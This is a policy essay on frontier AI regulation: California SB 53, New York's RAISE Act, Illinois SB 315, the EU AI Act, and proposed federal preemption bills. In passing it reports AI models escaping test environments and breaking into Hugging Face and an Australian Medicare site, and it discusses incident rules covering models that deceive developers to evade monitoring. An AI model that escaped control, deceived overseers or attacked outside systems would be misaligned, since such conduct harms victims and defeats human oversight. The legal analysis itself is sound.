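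The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener had rewritten the bill to follow the expert report that Newsom commissioned. The new law kept the 10^26 threshold, which left Newsom's first objection unaddressed. It dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement, the audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.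 The other two states then copied most of SB 53, so the veto still shapes American frontier law.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

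The company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model acting in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The company must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries cover the months before release, when general law requires little disclosure, but the public will not see them.

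The statute does not set the content of the framework. Suppose one company promises to stop training if a model can design a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The first promise is easier to break, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A company can also choose which document the law will hold it to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

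Still, the duty to comply is a real change. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework was liable only if someone could show deception or another ordinary legal wrong. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so the embarrassment would probably do more harm to the company than the fine.

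The rules on accidents are narrower than they first appear. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
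- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last of these could apply. California could argue that models which escape from a test environment have deceived their developer. OpenAI could reply that breaking out is different from deceiving, and that the test was meant to bring out hacking. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare website is even harder to fit into that category. These were the best-known accidents of 2026, and the law was written for such accidents, but it quite possibly didn't require anyone to report either one.

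Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, the statute would have required OpenAI to report it to California, but not to tell the victim. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to the Australian agency.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection does not extend to reports made to outside evaluators, so it might give little help to the two former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. Employees can still use California's general whistleblower statute.

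### New York's faster deadline and Illinois' audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The version passed in June would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amended law also lacks the audit requirement in earlier drafts and sets lower fines.

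What remains of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is mostly the same as California's SB 53, but with a shorter deadline for reporting critical incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Both laws define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to accidents outside that definition. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

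New York also created a specialised office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers must fund. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. This power could become the most important difference from California's law, because the office could require reports on near misses without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest of the state frontier laws. It is the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rest of SB 315 follows the "same core regulatory template" as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

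The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to let auditors see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its public documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Accenture might not qualify as Anthropic's auditor under these rules.

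But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good or the model is safe, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak framework. The audit will be most useful for catching a company that doesn't do what it says, which is hard to detect from outside. The first audits are not due until 2028.

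### The European duties

The EU requires more than compliance with commitments a company writes for itself. *Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 55*. A company that fully followed a weak framework could still break these rules, because the Commission may judge that it has not mitigated the risk.

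Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets, or is expected to meet, the compute threshold, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reports.

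"Mitigate" is a very broad requirement, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also accept deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, which range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much better than any of the American definitions.

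Britain hosted the 2023 summit on frontier AI but has no comparable law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
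| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add models |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required; code signatories give one to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
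| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

### Does any of them require approval?

None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. New York and Illinois do bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but this is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and neither statute lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

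The Commission has greater power. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them in the EU and fine their providers. It can therefore stop a release, but providers do not have to wait for its consent before putting a model on sale.

These laws require more than paperwork, but they don't create a licensing system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure and make a company keep to its own framework. Illinois adds a check on whether it has. The EU sets duties of its own and can act if a company's precautions fall short. All four are far milder than a licence, which matters to opponents who mainly fear delay, but they leave the decision to release with the developer, which is a concern for supporters who fear that the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

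### The record so far

California's law has been in force for less than a year, and much of the evidence about it is secret. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many critical incidents developers have reported, if any.

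The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court about the meaning of a document that the defendant wrote. A company that loses can reword the ambiguous passage in its own favour in the next version, as long as it publishes its reasons.

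When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws, although the penalty he seeks for each violation is far below SB 53's maximum. He may have thought the older laws fitted an escape from a test better than SB 53, whose definition of an incident depends on deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk. No fine or court ruling under SB 53 seems to have been reported by early December 2026, and there can be none under the New York and Illinois laws, which have not yet taken effect.

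Enforcement began sooner in Europe. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. The Office sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

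Press accounts differ on what those 30 companies had to explain. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing their replies about safety and security, and that some of the companies were Chinese. Mondaq's more detailed account says the Commission asked this larger group about copyright and training data, which is probably right. If so, the number does not show that Europe is investigating 30 companies over dangerous models. A request also does not establish that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can itself evaluate the model.

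The agent break-ins have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers say the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

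The official's reading would close an important gap, but it stretches the Act's wording. A company normally puts a product on the market by supplying it to somebody, and OpenAI did not supply its test model to Hugging Face. But the Act also requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from developing a model, and this requirement would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. Both arguments are reasonable, and a fine based on the official's reading would almost certainly be challenged in court.

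No such fine had been reported by early December, but the Commission is preparing for slow cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a company could be fined in 2036 for something it did in 2026.

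## Should Congress replace the state laws, and with what?

California, New York and Illinois wrote the main American statutes for frontier developers. Congress could override all three with a valid federal law, which lawyers call preemption. If it did so without enacting duties of its own, only general law would bind developers in the United States. It could also replace the state laws with federal duties, which might be stricter than the states' current ones. Most of the American argument about whether to regulate frontier development has become an argument about which of these Congress would do.

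### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state gives developers 3 days to report a serious incident, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 15. If the federal law is a floor, it overrides only weaker state laws, so the 3-day deadline still applies. If it is a ceiling, it overrides stronger ones too, and developers have 15 days everywhere. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their own rules but doesn't set a federal rule in their place.

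| The state's own deadline | Federal floor of 15 days | Federal ceiling of 15 days | Moratorium with no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 15 days | None |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days | None |
| No deadline | 15 days | 15 days | None |

A federal floor and a federal ceiling work equally well for a state with a weak law or none. They differ only where a state has gone further than Congress, or later wants to. A ceiling can also be strict. If Congress set it at 2 days, it would be stricter than any state law in the table.

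Real statutes are harder to rank than deadlines. If the state's 3-day rule covered only incidents that injure somebody, while the federal 15-day rule covered every loss of control, the state law would be faster and the federal law broader. A court could compare them clause by clause and keep the 3-day deadline for injuries, or compare them as a whole and strike down the state law. If Congress set a federal floor, it would need to specify which comparison courts should make.

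### Preemption without Congress

In 2025 Republicans attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have replaced every AI-specific state law with "essentially nothing", according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the campaign for the moratorium, also voted to remove it.

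The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without a statute. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and barred states with such laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. The task force can only sue, and to win, it must persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides the state's statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment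 on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The order has still had some effect. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 on high-risk uses of AI, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notices to the public. Colorado may have had other reasons to replace the law, but a state facing an expensive lawsuit can give up a law it might have defended successfully.

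In Utah, a White House letter was enough to stop HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

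On 20 March the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) lists the protections offered in return, which concerned children, scams, energy costs and digital replicas of people's voices or faces. The White House opposed creating a new AI regulator and relied partly on industry-led standards. For frontier developers, the plan would have been close to a moratorium on state regulation. As National Law Review pointed out, the framework had no legal force of its own.

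Then Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the administration's worries changed. By early May it was considering an order requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, compared the idea to drug approval. The order Trump signed in early June was much weaker. It invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

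The voluntary approach lasted about ten days. On 12 June the government used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock, a legal researcher who studies AI, calls this an abrupt "de facto licensing regime". He takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

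In this episode, the government blocked a model even though, without a statute, it had no agreed standard for doing so. Inaction by Congress therefore doesn't protect a company from interference. A developer might reasonably prefer a law that states the grounds for blocking a model and lets a court review the decision.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Their draft would have created federal duties and, in return, barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

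Developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Breaking the rules could have cost them $1 million a day. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, though its text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

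Bullock thinks it would be reasonable to replace those three laws with stronger federal versions, but he worries that the draft might displace much more. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can confidently predict how courts would read it. Trahan's office itself named other laws the draft would displace, including a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

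The sponsors narrowed the clause and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would still put a ceiling on state rules, but in fewer areas, roughly those where it would set federal rules.

On some points the federal rules would be stricter than the state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California's law counts only those that cause death or injury. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the federal definition.

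The FRONTIER Act would also place heavier duties on some companies than the state laws do. It defines a "large" developer as one that has trained a frontier model, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending has only the lighter duties under the state laws, because its revenue is below $500 million, but the Act would require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

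Licensed auditors would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, which private certification schemes often fail to do.

The text has two flaws. First, officials could raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Second, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks and hire auditors, but the preemption would begin immediately and never expire. If ARI is right, neither the states nor the federal government would have required a framework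 for about a year.

ARI also complains that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer. This is mostly true. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. But the bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and the developer would still decide whether to release a model that posed a lesser risk.

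On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite under which federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption for years, has not signed on to the changes.

### The rival proposals

In the Senate, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar duty in 2024. The Senate bill would let the government block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws,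 but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that she had publicly raised concerns. On 7 October Cantwell released her own framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under the framework, NIST, the federal standards agency, would set safety standards for frontier models, and both the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. An aide said enforcement would be settled later.

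The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is the most demanding of the bipartisan proposals. They published an outline on 19 November and a draft about two weeks later. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

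The draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before use, even by the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would start after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

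| Proposal | Coverage | Main duties | Federal power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, incident reports, audits every six months | No clear power | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Models above 10^26 operations; duties rise with revenue and AI spending | Framework, incident reports, yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Ceiling in three areas |
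| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November rewrite | Frontier developers | Adds broader incident reports and audits of self-improvement | Yes | Floor |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | Duty of care | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides them; extent unknown |
| Cantwell's framework | Frontier models | Federal standards, continuous testing, audits, incident reports | Not decided | No position reported |
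| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Federal standards, government evaluators, liability for models' unintended acts | Yes, including emergency orders | Floor |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill with a full licensing scheme, under which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues found that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's rewrite would all let the government block a dangerous model and would leave stronger state laws in force. They call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. That fairly describes how much it demands, but a reader who mainly fears delay would rank it near the bottom on the same facts.

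Anthropic has also shared a draft with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if a federal judge agreed. Under the Senate draft, the government acts first and the company goes to court afterwards. In an emergency, waiting for a hearing may take too long. But if the government can act first, an administration could punish a company it dislikes, and the company may lose its customers before it wins in court months later. A statute could allow a short emergency order and require a judge to approve any extension.

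A bill written in response to an accident can still fail to cover it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the break-in began during a test.

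### One rulebook or fifty

Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from businesses that he expects to adopt AI faster. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

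The estimate depends almost entirely on those assumptions. If federal taxes take about 17% of what the economy produces, $561 billion in revenue requires roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output. If state laws slowed adoption by only a tenth as much as Wagener assumes, the saving would fall to about $95 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. The same analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025, and of the three frontier statutes, a governor had signed only California's SB 53 by then. The frontier statutes bind a few developers and do not regulate how a hospital or a shop uses AI, so repealing them would probably do little to speed adoption.

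At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument that does not rely on a number. He said that some states require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He expects states to define AI products differently too, and small companies to be hurt most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

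So far, this problem hardly exists for frontier developers. The three state laws are very similar and require little of small companies, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all of them. Schruers could fairly answer that other states may pass different laws, and that New York's new office can already add its own reporting rules.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from experience with earlier digital technologies. It argues that a federal framework must be a "unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This is a good reason for Congress to set one standard, but it doesn't settle how strict that standard should be. It also counts against setting only a federal minimum, since rules would still differ if any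 state went further.

State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down other state laws. Bullock's reading of the phrase "specifically regulating" lends some support to that warning. Fiefia, who signed the letter, describes the states as laboratories whose experiments Congress can copy. Congress did so in the June draft, parts of which repeat SB 53 almost word for word. He also says that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The events of 2026 support this, since few people in January expected models to break out of their tests and attack other companies.

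The legislators' case is weakest on states' capacity to regulate. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors paid by the developers may compete by being lenient. The federal government has more experts, more money and access to classified information. The risks also cross state lines, since a model that escapes from a test in California can attack victims anywhere. Fiefia accepts much of this, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington while states handle matters such as children's safety and fraud. Provided that Washington acts, his position on frontier development is closer to the preemption camp's than it appears in his letter.

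EPIC would have Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Butler thinks ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve direct disagreements between state and federal law. In its simplest form, this doctrine overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both. The two deadlines in the example don't conflict in this way, because a developer that reports on the third day also meets the 15-day limit. The objection is that the strongest rule isn't always the best one. If a state demanded a report within an hour, developers would send officials guesses, and if Congress matched that rule, the problem would become national.

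Conservatives are also divided. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Someone who distrusts Washington may dislike both a federal AI regulator and a federal order that stops Texas from having its own.

These disagreements would narrow under a well-designed federal ceiling. If it covered only the subjects Congress had regulated, matched the strongest state rule on each, and took effect on the same day as the federal duties, it would remove little existing protection. It would still prevent states from responding to unexpected problems, which is the best remaining argument for a floor. The case for a ceiling is much weaker if the federal duties are vague or take effect after the ceiling does.

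### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is weak evidence about frontier rules, since people who voted over data centres may have been thinking of their electricity bills. More directly, a survey from earlier in the year found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

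The new majority has said more about investigations than about a bill. Incoming committee leaders have promised hearings on AI companies, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some of the committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority.

The signals on preemption are clearer. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, says he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set a floor. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so her framework matters more than it did in October. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding standards and a floor.

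But 56 senators are not enough to pass most bills, which need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", but his administration blocked Fable 5, and he later signed an accord with AI companies that acknowledges legislation may make sense.

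Each side can therefore block what the other most wants. Republicans need Democratic votes to pass a ceiling, and Democrats need Trump's signature or a large Republican revolt to pass strong federal duties. A deal is still possible, because the industry might accept government testing in return for a ceiling on a few subjects, and Democrats might accept that ceiling if the duties were strong enough. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks disclosure and outside auditing could move fastest because both developers and safety advocates support them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

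Few people expect Congress to replace the state laws soon. In September Obernolte hoped for a House vote in December, and Lieu still wants his shutdown bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. None of the frontier bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by the time it ends will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about preemption in their December debate, but Keith reports that none of them was confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year.

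Delay favours the states, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress can pass anything. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia will be in Utah's Senate. If more states pass frontier laws, the industry will have a stronger case for a single rulebook, but Congress will find it harder to justify one that is weaker than the laws it replaces.
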